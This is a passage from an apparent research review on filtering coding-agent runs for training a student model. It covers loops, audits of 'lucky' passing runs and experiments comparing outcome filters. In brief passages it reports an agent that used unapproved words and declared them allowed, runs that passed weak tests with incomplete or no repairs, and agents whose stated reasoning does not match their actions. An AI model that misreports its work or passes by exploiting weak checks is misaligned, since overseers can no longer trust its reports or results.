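### What the objective rewards

Let *D* be the set of runs that pass the outcome filter. Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters θ to minimise

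L(θ) = − Σ over runs in *D* Σₜ Σⱼ log π_θ(*a*ₜ,ⱼ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ,₁ … *a*ₜ,ⱼ₋₁)

where *a*ₜ,ⱼ is the *j*-th token of the thought and action at step *t*, and *h*ₜ is again the history before that step. The test result affects only the choice of *D*, and inside the sum every token has the same weight. In the looping version of the `page_count` run, three of the ten steps reopen `paging.py`. If the steps are about equally long, 30% of the terms train the student to reopen a file it has just read.

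The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies in *D*. If agents in the passing runs reopen a file needlessly one time in ten, the student that minimizes the loss will do the same. The objective is a sum over steps, so the student still learns something from thirty good steps when the thirty-first is bad. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), which proposes a way to construct cleaner runs for coding agents, therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that a run's training value is "bounded by its weakest step".

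Even with equal weights, a token to which the student already assigns a probability near 1 barely changes the student, while an unlikely token changes it more. An odd habit of the teacher's that the student would never have shown by itself can therefore produce a larger update than a routine good step.

### How much an outcome filter removes

Faulty runs fail more often, so an outcome filter does remove some of them. An invented example shows how many might remain. Suppose a teacher makes 1,000 runs and loops in 40% of them. Looping runs pass 30% of the time and take 73 steps, while clean runs pass 60% of the time and take 36 steps. (The lengths are those of the two Pygments runs.)

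| | Looping runs | Clean runs | Looping share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs before the filter | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Runs after the filter | 120 | 360 | 25% |
| Steps before the filter | 29,200 | 21,600 | 57% |
| Steps after the filter | 8,760 | 12,960 | 40% |

A quarter of the passing runs still contain a loop, and because these runs are long, they supply about 40% of the training steps. Most of those steps may be good, since a looping run also contains ordinary work. Looping runs get about 40% of the weight in training if the trainer sums the loss over all tokens, as in the formula above, but 25% if the trainer first averages the loss within each run.

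In general, the filter multiplies the odds of a fault by the pass rate of runs with the fault divided by the pass rate of runs without it. Here that ratio is 0.3/0.6, or one half, so the odds fall from 2:3 to 1:3. Real ratios can be close to one half. In the coding puzzles of Chen, Singh and colleagues, 15% of the small model Qwen3-8B's looping runs passed, compared with 32% of its other runs, a ratio of 0.47. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 52% and 88%, a ratio of 0.59.

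If a fault doesn't affect the result, the ratio is 1 and the filter doesn't make the fault any rarer. For example, an agent that makes a correct repair, then says it will run a test but skips it, passes as often as one that runs the test. The outcome filter should therefore work worst on redundant calls and intent mismatches, and somewhat better on loops, because they use up an agent's limited number of steps.

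### How repetition reinforces itself

Loops are a special case because a language model can fall into one without having seen many in training. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) took a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles and fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the sentence's tokens, and further copies raised it more until it levelled off. The model had few examples to learn this from, since immediate sentence repetition occurs at a rate of about 0.02% in its training text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports the effect in larger models too, even for strings of random tokens.

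A likely explanation is that copying from the context usually works, because names and set phrases recur. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as a learned skill that models, especially small ones, can fall back on when they are unsure what comes next.

Repetitive training data seems to strengthen the tendency. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted text from each of five collections into six parts by the share of word pairs that repeated an earlier pair, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text, amplifying the repetition in the data more than tenfold. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two sets of instructions. The share of repeated pairs was 15.1% in the model's output after training on a set with 5.5%, and 54.1% after training on a set with 10.3%.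 The Llama comparison is weaker evidence because the two sets also differed in subject and style.

A student can also loop much more than its teacher. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave models competition mathematics problems and had them always choose the most probable next token. The student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B.

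Their explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that at some point the teacher makes the right next move 70% of the time and revisits earlier work 30% of the time. The student hasn't learned which of five plausible moves is right, so it splits the 70% evenly among them, giving each 14%. Revisiting earlier work is easy to learn and keeps its 30%. If the student always takes the most probable action, it will revisit earlier work every time it reaches that point. For a coding agent, reopening a file is easier to imitate than choosing the right edit, so a teacher's occasional rereading could become a student's habit.

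Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with small models trained on a graph puzzle, in which the model must find the correct branch out of five and can return to the start at any time. They then replaced one training example in a thousand with a pure loop, which made the probability of continuing a loop rise toward 1 as the loop went on. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. The effect is probably milder in filtered agent data, because an agent must leave its loop to finish the task and pass, so the run contains several examples of repeating the loop but also one of leaving it.

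The evidence that this carries over from text to tool calls is mixed. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that agents attend strongly to the matching positions in their own earlier replies, as if those were examples to imitate. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points across eight environments when it saw its whole history, and 68.9 when a program periodically cleared most of it. But Chen, Singh and colleagues found that a record of an earlier call can also prevent a repeat. In tests on 300 agent histories, Qwen3-8B repeated the most recent call 3.3% of the time when they kept that call and its result in the history, and 48.8% when they deleted both.

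An agent may take a single earlier call as a sign that the job is done, but see several identical calls in a row as a pattern that it continues. The experiment varied only one record, so it does not settle this. It does suggest that an agent that can see its full history won't loop merely because it has made a call once. Even so, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of its runs with the full history.

Newer models may also be less vulnerable. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the history. The more errors they planted, the more new errors the models made, and larger models did no better. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected.

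Removing bad examples is a limited remedy, because the imitation objective has no term that discourages a bad step. Chen, Singh and colleagues used 8,000 pairs of actions, each with a looping action and the action with which the same agent later broke out. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate only the second action of each pair reduced the share of tasks with a loop from 57.3% to 37.7%. Training it to prefer the second action to the first reduced the share to 6.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on solved runs left it at 42.7%.

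### Why a student may need untidy runs

The argument against strict process checks is that a student trained only on a teacher's clean runs isn't shown what to do after its own mistakes. When it acts alone, those mistakes lead to situations that never occur in the clean runs.

Ross and Bagnell gave this a mathematical form in 2010. Let ε be the probability that the student departs from the teacher's action at a step, measured on histories from the teacher's own runs, and let *T* be the number of steps. In the worst case the student never gets back on track. A mistake at step *t* then costs all the remaining steps, and adding these costs up gives a total that grows with the square of *T*. If *J* is the expected total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1, the bound is

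*J*(student) ≤ *J*(teacher) + *T*²ε

With ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 1.3 for a run of 36 steps and 5.3 for a run of 73, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the maximum extra cost. This effect is called compounding error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also gives a much better bound, *uT*ε, for a student whose error rate is ε on the histories it produces itself. Here *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can recover within three steps, *u* is about 3 and the bound for 73 steps drops to 0.22.

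Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), trains for this. The student acts, the teacher labels each situation the student reached with the action the teacher would have taken, and the student trains on all the labels collected so far. Then the cycle repeats. DAgger beat earlier methods in a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros.

Later theory has qualified the case for DAgger. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that asking the teacher for labels cannot improve on plain imitation in the worst case. According to a result reviewed in *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), asking does help when mistakes are recoverable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) adds that DAgger's practical benefits may come partly from something other than task length. Coding suits DAgger fairly well, since an agent can usually undo a bad edit.

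Researchers have since applied the idea to language-model agents. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes student and teacher turns within a run and reports consistent gains for small coding models. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) also builds runs partly from the student's own actions, but its experiments suggest that these runs need filtering beyond unit tests. Evidently, both the situations the student reaches and clean demonstrations can be useful.

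Lan and colleagues give an example from their simulated store, where the task was to buy a black wall lamp for under $100. The expert model clicked on a table lamp by mistake, noticed, and went back to the search page. Their student model could complete this task from the beginning, but it had not learned to recover from the mistake. When they started it from the page with the wrong lamp, it failed to go back.

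Results from the graph puzzle of Pipis and colleagues support the same conclusion. A model trained on examples that never entered a wrong branch found the goal about 20% of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. Accuracy rose to about 72%, with random sampling of the next token, when the examples included some wrong branches and returns.

This argument is a much stronger reason to keep some untidy steps than others. An agent that makes a wrong edit, sees a test fail and reverts the edit has reached a new situation and shown how to recover from it. An agent that reads an unchanged file twice is almost exactly where it was before, so the repeat adds very little coverage. Even with the wrong edit, the student needs to learn only the reversal, and loss masking can exclude the edit from the training loss. A teacher's mistakes are also useful only if they resemble the student's.

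A second objection is that a process check could skew the training set toward easy tasks even more than filtering by success already does. *From Patches to Trajectories* found that, with each of two strong teachers, 65% to 70% of the software tasks contributed nothing to the training set because the teacher never passed them. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of attempts at the easiest. If agents behave similarly, a rule that discards every looping run will discard many of the few successes on hard tasks. This is a good reason to rank runs within a task or a group of similar tasks, as Zheng and colleagues do.

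### An early test on school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of outcome and process feedback on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), before today's tool-using agents existed. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems in two ways. The outcome version used the *STaR* method and trained on the model's own solutions that reached the right answer. The process version trained on complete solutions written by people. At test time, each model produced 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer.

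| | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome version | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process version | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The answers were about equally good, but the outcome version reached right answers through faulty reasoning nearly twice as often. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day and the model must calculate how many he uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct 12.

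The figures for faulty reasoning are noisy. The outcome version's rate is 7.9% if both human raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if only one did. The two versions also learned from different writers, so the gap isn't due to the filter alone. In a closer test, Uesato and colleagues started from the process version and applied outcome filtering to its own solutions. Wrong answers fell to 20.2%. Faulty reasoning went from 11.4% to 12.1%, so outcome filtering didn't reduce it or clearly make it worse.

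They expected outcome filtering to miss relatively few faults in mathematics, because a wrong step there usually makes the answer wrong. A coding agent can waste twenty steps and still submit a correct patch, so an outcome filter should reveal even less about its process.

That experiment is dated, since the model's only tool was a calculator and people had to check the reasoning by hand. Later work measures process faults in agents automatically. *From Patches to Trajectories* compares ordinary passing runs with reconstructed ones in which agents reread files 31% less often. On new tasks, a student trained on the reconstructed runs reread files 19.5% less often than one trained on the ordinary runs, and its runs were 10.3% shorter. This is good evidence that students copy habits as well as solutions, but weaker evidence for filtering, because the method builds new runs with help from the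 reference patch instead of selecting from existing ones.

### What each argument predicts

Both arguments imply that a student trained on runs without certain faults will show fewer of those faults, but they differ on whether it will also solve more tasks. A fair experiment needs training sets of equal size and similar difficulty, because a process check removes runs and the clean runs that remain tend to come from easier tasks. It should also measure the student's behaviour separately from its resolve rate, because in the mathematics experiment the answers alone would have shown almost no difference.

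| Experiment | If copied faults matter more | If missing recoveries matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Train on equal numbers of clean or untidy passing runs | The clean set gives an equal or higher resolve rate | The clean set gives a lower resolve rate, mainly on long or hard tasks |
| Mask faulty steps and keep the runs | About as good as dropping the runs | Better than dropping the runs |
| Add failed runs on hard tasks, without masking | Little gain, or a loss | A gain, mainly on hard tasks |
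| Start the student just after a mistake | The student trained on clean runs recovers at least as often | The student trained on clean runs recovers less often |

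## Audits of how often passing runs contain these faults

Several research groups have inspected recorded runs without training anything on them. Their estimates of how many passing runs are faulty range from about one in ten to about half, mostly because the groups count different things as faults.

### How AgentLens scores a run

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,614 runs that eight models made with OpenHands on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It kept the tasks with at least five passing runs, which left 47 tasks and 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

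Their program, AgentLens, compares each run with a branching reference made by merging five other passing runs on the same task. The reference never includes the run being scored. Suppose one agent repairs `page_count` in the seven steps shown earlier, while another finds and reads the file and then edits it immediately. The reference begins with the search and reading steps they share, then splits into two branches, and a new run can match either. The program treats steps as equivalent if they read overlapping parts of a file or run similar searches, even if the commands differ.

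AgentLens also labels each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The label depends on the earlier steps, so opening `paging.py` counts as exploration before the edit and verification after it. AgentLens then scores the run from 0 to 100, mainly on how much of the reference the run covers and how orderly its stages are.

Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run Ideal if it scores at least 70, Lucky if it scores below 47, and Solid if it scores in between. Of the passing runs, 20.2% were Ideal, 69.1% were Solid and 10.7%, or 122 runs, were Lucky. The cutoff of 47 comes from a pilot study, in which a threshold of 46.4 on a related score best separated passing runs from failing ones, so a Lucky run is roughly one that passed with a score more typical of failing runs.

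The Lucky rate also depends on which runs go into the references. When Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the references without any runs by the model being scored, the rate was 8.3%. It rose to 9.2% when they also removed Lucky runs from the references.

### What the lucky passes look like

A second set of rules sorts the 122 Lucky runs into five groups.

| Group | Runs | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|
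| Repeated attempts until something worked | 42 | 35.6 |
| Incomplete repair that the tests accepted | 41 | 12.1 |
| Quick repair with no verification | 19 | 3.2 |
| Valid repair by an unusual route | 15 | 15.5 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 |

About half of these runs (the incomplete and unverified repairs) did too little work, and 47 did too much. A process filter that looks for loops and redundant calls would miss most of the runs that did too little. The 15 unusual repairs probably shouldn't count as lucky, and excluding them lowers the Lucky rate to 9.4%. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it and tested the fix, but scored only 37 because its route differed from the reference.

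The excessive exploration run is the clearest case of looping. GPT-4.1 used 100 steps and 2.62 million tokens to make a one-line fix to the web framework Django. It ran the relevant tests at step 43 and they passed, but it kept exploring for the remaining 57 steps, and the last five returned the same directory listing. An outcome filter would keep this run, and more than half of its steps would train a student model to continue after finishing the task.

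Some of the luck comes from the tasks. One task from the Python library Requests accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky runs. Sahoo and colleagues describe two passing runs on this task in which the agent never edited the source code. Either the tests passed without a repair or the logs are missing the edit. Either way, the problem is in the data, and a better description of the agent's behavior would not fix it.

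### Waste is common in good runs too

AgentLens separately counts five kinds of waste, which are closer to the faults that process checks look for. In a regression loop, the agent repeatedly returns to an earlier stage of work, and in a blind retry, it repeats a failed action, such as an edit, without diagnosing the failure. The program doesn't count behaviour that appears in the reference. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one instance of each kind.

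| Kind of waste | All passing runs | Failing runs | Ideal runs | Lucky runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 50.7 | 47.6 | 57.2 | 24.6 |
| Blind retries | 46.0 | 44.9 | 44.5 | 39.3 |
| Regression loops | 38.7 | 39.5 | 47.6 | 18.0 |
| Cyclic patterns | 33.6 | 44.5 | 41.5 | 15.6 |
| Unnecessary exploration | 6.1 | 9.6 | 6.6 | 0.8 |

The outcome filter barely changes most of these rates. Redundant steps appear in 49.5% of all 1,815 runs and 50.7% of the passing ones. Cyclic patterns fall from 37.7% to 33.6%. This fits the earlier prediction that filtering by result should reduce faults that rarely cause failure the least, and loops somewhat more.

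More surprisingly, the last two columns show that every kind of waste is more common in Ideal runs than in Lucky ones. Sahoo and colleagues attribute a similar pattern between passing and failing runs to length. Ideal runs are long and thorough, which gives the program more steps to flag, while a three-step run has little room for a loop. Some of the flagged steps also seem likely to be ordinary debugging, such as going back to read more code after a test fails.

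Lucky runs with blind retries waste 11.4 steps on them on average, compared with 2.7 in Ideal runs. A filter based on the number of wasted steps would therefore be better at finding bad runs than one that discards any run with a blind retry, which would remove nearly half of the Ideal runs.

### Good scores and good processes rank models differently

The Lucky rate ranges from 0.5% to 23.2% of passing runs, depending on the model. The table ranks the models by the average AgentLens score of their passing runs.

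| Model | Process rank | Pass-rate rank | Pass rate | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 86.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 8 | 34.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 7 | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 | 6 | 45.9% | 15.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 77.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 7 | 4 | 64.6% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 5 | 59.9% | 23.2% |

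No model has the same rank on both measures. GPT-4o moves up five places. To check whether this was only because it solved the easy tasks, Sahoo and colleagues compared the models on the 22 tasks that all eight had solved, and the process ranking stayed the same.

The two Opus models are the most useful comparison for someone choosing a teacher. Both pass often, but Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 quick, unverified repairs, a difference that the pass rates don't show. Training on passing runs from Opus 4.6 would therefore give a student many more examples of submitting without a test than training on those from Opus 4.5.

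### Audits with other definitions

Wu and colleagues audited more than 16,000 attempts at the ClawTrack tasks by 21 models. An attempt counts as a reliable pass only if it scores at least 0.75 for its result and at least 0.60 for its process. They report that the process requirement filters out 21.2% of lucky passes. It is unclear what this is a percentage of, but they probably mean that about a fifth of the attempts with a good enough result fell short on process. In one such attempt, the agent got a perfect score for its result but only 0.38 for its process, because it spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it came across the answer.

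The 21.2% rate probably depends heavily on the minimum process score of 0.60. On the tasks without images or video, 12 of the 20 models tested have average process scores below 0.60, and the highest average is only 0.67, so many attempts must score close to that minimum.

Process scores and task success had a correlation of 0.466 in this audit, so differences in process score account for about a fifth of the variation in success (0.466² ≈ 0.22). The two are related, but a test result is a poor substitute for looking at the process. Wu and colleagues also cite *OpenClawBench* (2026), a large collection of real agent runs built to study the same mismatch between results and process. They say it does not score how well the agent reasons at each step.

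Li and colleagues randomly sampled 1,024 passing runs from a large training corpus whose runs all came from one teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and 13.6% had at least one of the faults that the Dirty Pattern Indicator penalizes. The rate was 1.0% among the 1,024 runs they selected for high TQS and 64.3% among the 1,024 they selected for low TQS. All of these runs had at most 32,768 tokens, a limit that removed most of the passing runs in the corpus. Longer runs have more room for loops, so 13.6% is probably too low for the whole corpus.

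They also divided their scoring records into ten equal groups by TQS. The resolve rate rose at every step, from 54.1% in the lowest group to 86.9% in the highest. Both figures overstate the teacher's pass rates because the 413,278 records include the passing runs twice. The corpus has 258,134 unique runs, of which 155,144 passed, and those two numbers add up to exactly 413,278. Counting each run once gives about 37% for the lowest group and 77% for the highest, so the relationship is stronger than the published figures show. Easy tasks may explain part of the relationship, since they tend to produce both tidy runs and passing ones. Even so, more than a third of the runs in the lowest group passed, and an outcome filter would keep all of those.

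The broadest definition of a fault gives one of the highest rates. In *Signals*, Chen and colleagues asked three annotators whether customer-service runs from τ-bench contained enough evidence for a developer to form an idea of how to improve the agent. The majority answered yes for 26 of the 63 successful runs (41.3%) in a random sample. Annotators could also choose a run because it was an excellent example, but the majority never gave that as the main reason in this sample, so the main reason for all 26 was a problem with the agent's actions or conversation. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 54%.

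### Errors and repetition in terminal runs

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs from seven models in each of three agent programs. They focused on the 1,184 failed runs and marked the step in each after which the agent never recovered. In 15% of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repeating the same approach. These runs accounted for 29% of the steps wasted after that point. In another 24%, the agent mainly kept trying to fix the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of those wasted steps.

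An outcome filter discards the failed runs, so its users mainly need to know about the 610 that succeeded. In 71% of those, the agent recovered from at least one error. A process check that rejected every run with an error would discard most of the successes, along with the examples of recovery that a student model may need.

The agent's response to errors is a better guide. Before the point of no return, agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. Successful recovery attempts took a median of 5 steps, while unsuccessful ones took 12. A check could therefore allow short attempts and penalize long ones, though a hard bug can also take a long time to fix.

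### Mismatches between thoughts and actions

Intent mismatch is much harder to count. Li and colleagues' word-list score probably produces too many false positives to give a usable rate, and AgentLens checks the order of an agent's actions but not whether they match its thoughts.

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) describes a more direct method for agents that operate phones. For each step, it checks whether the agent took a known correct action and whether the agent's reasoning implied that action. For example, when an agent has to save an alarm, the step has an execution gap if the agent reasons that it should press Save but presses Cancel, and a reasoning gap if it reasons that it should press Cancel but presses Save.

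Reasoning gaps are more worrying in training data than execution gaps. In a reasoning gap, the action is correct, so the run can easily pass, and a student model trained on it would learn to give reasons that don't explain its actions. An execution gap is more likely to make the run fail, although an agent can often undo a wrong press.

This method separates a mismatch from ordinary incompetence, which a word list can't do. But when the thought implies one wrong action and the agent takes a different wrong action, the method marks both as wrong and misses the mismatch. It also needs a known correct action at every step. Benchmarks for phone agents provide one, but a coding agent can often take any of several reasonable next steps. Adding a question about mismatch to a model judge's rubric, as suggested earlier, would avoid this requirement, though someone would first have to test the judge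 against human readers.

### How far the checks agree with people

Li and colleagues tested TQS on pairs of passing runs from the same task. They chose runs with high, middle and low scores on 300 tasks and divided the resulting 900 pairs among five software-engineering students who didn't know the scores. Each student saw every assigned pair in both orders. The verdict changed with the order for 176 pairs, which Li and colleagues set aside as ties. The students preferred the run with the higher TQS in 78.7% of the other 724 pairs.

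That is good agreement for a score so easy to compute, but leaving out the ties overstates it. Of all 900 pairs, the students clearly agreed with TQS on 63%, clearly disagreed on 17% and gave inconsistent answers on 20%. Agreement was highest, at 85.2%, for pairs with a high and a low score, so TQS is better suited to separating the extremes of a large pool than to choosing between two middling runs. Only one student judged each pair, so the study can't show how often two people would agree.

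*AgentDiagnose* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared a model judge's scores with human scores on 30 web-browsing runs. The average correlation across five qualities was 0.57. It was highest for whether the agent broke the task into parts (0.78) and lowest for backtracking and exploration (0.39). The low correlation matters because a filter needs to judge backtracking well to tell a useful recovery from aimless wandering. With only 30 runs, however, a measured correlation of 0.39 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.66.

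Wu and colleagues report a much higher correlation of 0.912 between their judge and the average of three human experts, on 50 turns from 25 tasks. Agreement was lowest for verification, at 0.886. The judge and the experts used the same rubrics, so the result shows that the judge applies the rubrics much as people do, but not that people without the rubrics would rank whole runs the same way. Ou and colleagues also gave people and the model the same criteria, so giving both the same criteria isn't enough to produce a correlation of 0.9. ClawTrack's criteria are specific to each task, which may explain much of the difference.

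To check AgentLens's labels on individual steps, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps. They agreed almost completely, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.933, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. AgentLens's labels matched the consensus on 93.8% of the 192 steps where the annotators reached one. Sahoo and colleagues do not report asking people whether the runs that AgentLens calls Lucky were worse, which is the judgement a developer would rely on when filtering.

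The three annotators in *Signals* agreed only moderately on whether a run was useful to a developer (an agreement coefficient of 0.477). When all three found a run useful, they usually agreed on the reason (0.829). Identifying a fault seems easier than deciding whether it matters. Zhao and colleagues report higher agreement (κ between 0.78 and 0.94), but their annotators all started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made their answers more similar.

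### From a fault rate to a training decision

A developer can't assume that a fault rate from one of these audits applies to another pool of runs. With the same agent program and the same 47 tasks, changing the teacher moved the Lucky rate from 0.5% to 23.2%. The rate depends on the tasks too, since ten of them produced 63.1% of the Lucky runs. Filtering out the Lucky runs would also leave fewer examples of those ten tasks, so the filter's effect on a student could come partly from the changed mix of tasks.

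A common fault may also do little harm. If a student model already rereads files as often as its teacher, training on a few more rereads will hardly change its behaviour. Some faults may come with useful behaviour, as in the Ideal runs, where thorough work and redundant steps often occur together.

Sahoo and colleagues propose an experiment comparing training on equal-sized sets of high-scoring and randomly chosen passing runs. They did not run it, but other groups have run close versions with different scores.

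## Training experiments that test the outcome filter itself

An outcome filter removes bad runs, but it also removes the good steps in failed runs, and sometimes every run on a hard task. Only training experiments can show whether filtering helps or hurts the student model overall. Many reports of success compare a student trained only on passing runs with the same model before training. This comparison shows that training helped, but unfiltered runs might have helped just as much. Testing the filter requires a second student trained on unfiltered runs, ideally the same number as the first student's passing runs.

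### Before and after training on passing runs

The early coding experiments had no such second student. Pan and colleagues measured how often their models got stuck, meaning they took the same action three times in a row. After training on passing runs, the stuck rate fell by 4.6 to 18.6 percentage points across several model sizes and two versions of SWE-bench. The exception was the 32-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Lite, whose rate was already low and rose by 1.5 points.

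Training on passing runs usually reduces looping, even if some of those runs contain loops. This is compatible with the argument that students copy their teachers' loops. An untrained model probably loops often because it doesn't know what to do next, and it could learn that from almost any competent run. The students could therefore loop less than they did before training, but more than if they had trained on cleaner runs.

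When Golubev and colleagues trained a model on its own passing runs, its resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified nearly doubled. The standard errors were below half a point, so the gain was well beyond chance. The share of tasks it solved at least once in ten attempts also rose, from 31% to 43%. But the untrained model's main weakness was badly formatted commands, so much of the gain may come from learning to use the tools, which it could also have done from failed runs with valid commands. When Pan and colleagues trained a model on its own runs, however, its resolve rate on SWE-bench Lite fell below its earlier 15.3%.

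Golubev and colleagues also warn about filtering in the reinforcement learning stage that followed, where training makes a model's actions more or less probable depending on the results of its own attempts. Developers often discard attempts that exceed the model's context limit. In this project, the model was often looping in those attempts, so discarding them removed the penalty for looping and could make loops more frequent. Supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty, so discarding a looping attempt only removes an example the model would imitate.

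### Two experiments in which the filter hurt

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, which describes the Nemotron-Terminal models, reports the largest comparison. The teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, attempted a large set of invented command-line tasks. The researchers then trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on all the runs, only the runs the teacher completed, or only the runs that passed their tests. Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 2.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

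| Runs kept | Number of runs | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 264,207 | 12.4 ± 2.3 |
| Completed | 104,603 | 6.7 ± 2.2 |
| Passing | 83,448 | 5.1 ± 2.1 |

The researchers conclude that strict filtering is harmful. They point out that it discards more than half of the data and suggest that failed runs also teach a student about errors and recovery. The gap between the first and last rows is 7.3 points, or about 2.4 standard errors if the margins in the table are standard errors. The gap between the two filtered sets is well within the noise, so the experiment doesn't show that selecting for success is worse than selecting for completion.

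It also can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the amount of data. The unfiltered set is 3.2 times as large as the passing set, and the student normally went through its data twice, so the student with unfiltered data also had about 3.2 times as much training. The paper's scaling experiment found that more data helps, but it tested nothing between 10% and 100% of the data, and both filtered sets are in that range.

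Another result in the same paper suggests that size is not the whole explanation. A language model had adapted existing problems for about 124,000 of the runs and invented tasks from a list of basic terminal skills for the other 140,000. A student trained only on the runs from the skill list scored 12.4, the same as the student trained on everything, so removing the adapted problems, 47% of the runs, did not lower the score. A student trained only on the adapted problems scored 6.2, although its training set was larger than either filtered set. The kind of task seems to matter a great deal, and the filters may have changed the mix of tasks as well as the number of runs.

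The paper also tries a milder filter on 226,313 runs on mathematics, coding and software problems. These tasks have no tests, so the filter could remove only unfinished runs. It removed 13% of the data, and the score was 9.7 without the filter and 8.1 with it, a difference within the margin of error. On the coding runs alone, it removed 37% of the data, and the score hardly changed, from 6.3 to 6.1.

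Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair test in *Terminal-World*. They ran the same teacher once on each of 5,723 new terminal tasks, and about 40% of the runs passed. They then trained students on all the runs, on the passing runs, and on a reduced set the same size as the passing set. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so the results are easiest to read as numbers of tasks solved.

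| Training set | Number of runs | Tasks solved, 8B student | Tasks solved, 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 5,700 | 14 | 19 |
| Reduced set | 2,300 | 11 | 16 |
| Passing runs only | 2,300 | 9 | 14 |
| All runs, with failed runs penalized | 5,700 | 8 | 13 |

Each student solved three fewer tasks when trained on the reduced set instead of the full set, and two fewer again when trained on the same number of runs, all of them passing. If the reduced set was a random sample, about 60% of its runs had failed, so the second drop compares mostly failed runs with only passing ones. Both students also did worse with the filtered set when they had three attempts per task. But a difference of two tasks out of 89 could easily be due to chance, so the result is better evidence that the filter didn't help much than that it did harm.

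The last row shows that training the student to make the failed runs less probable was worse than leaving them out. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the many correct steps in a failed run, since the penalty applies equally to all of them.

To support this, they gave 300 of the failed runs to four model judges and asked whether the agent had in fact completed the task. A majority of the judges said yes for 67.7% of the runs. Taken at face value, this means the filter threw away about 2,300 good runs, as many as it kept. The tests could well be too strict. A language model wrote them, and the checks ensured only that each test ran and failed before the agent started. They didn't ensure that a correct solution would pass.

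The judges could also be too lenient, since they only read the record of the run. Cheng and colleagues describe an agent that had to fix a document's layout using words from an approved list of synonyms. It used other words, declared that its replacements were allowed, and finished. A judge that believed the agent's account would count that run as a success. The four judges agreed with each other fairly well, but they may all make the same mistake.

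### When failed runs teach more than passing ones

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter student trained on 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than one trained on 8,100 passing runs by Claude Opus 4.6. Dataset size can't explain the difference, because the better student trained on less than a third as many runs.

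The comparison shows that how a teacher works can matter more than whether it succeeds, but it doesn't show that failure is an advantage, because the teacher changed along with the outcome. The researchers think the useful part of a run is how the teacher inspects its environment, acts on what it finds and verifies the result. In a separate test, masking the turns in which the teacher made targeted observations hurt the student more than masking the same number of random turns. An agent that already knows the answer may skip those observations, which would make its runs efficient but hard for a weaker model to learn from.

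The 8-billion-parameter student had trouble learning from the failed runs. A larger model may be better at learning a general method from a failed run, while a smaller one also copies the mistakes.

### Two experiments in which the filter helped

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, got the opposite result with a student that was already a strong coder. They started from 16,000 coding runs agents had made on a bare Linux system, without the software each repository needs. Tests often couldn't run there, so a model called Dockerless replaced them as the outcome filter.

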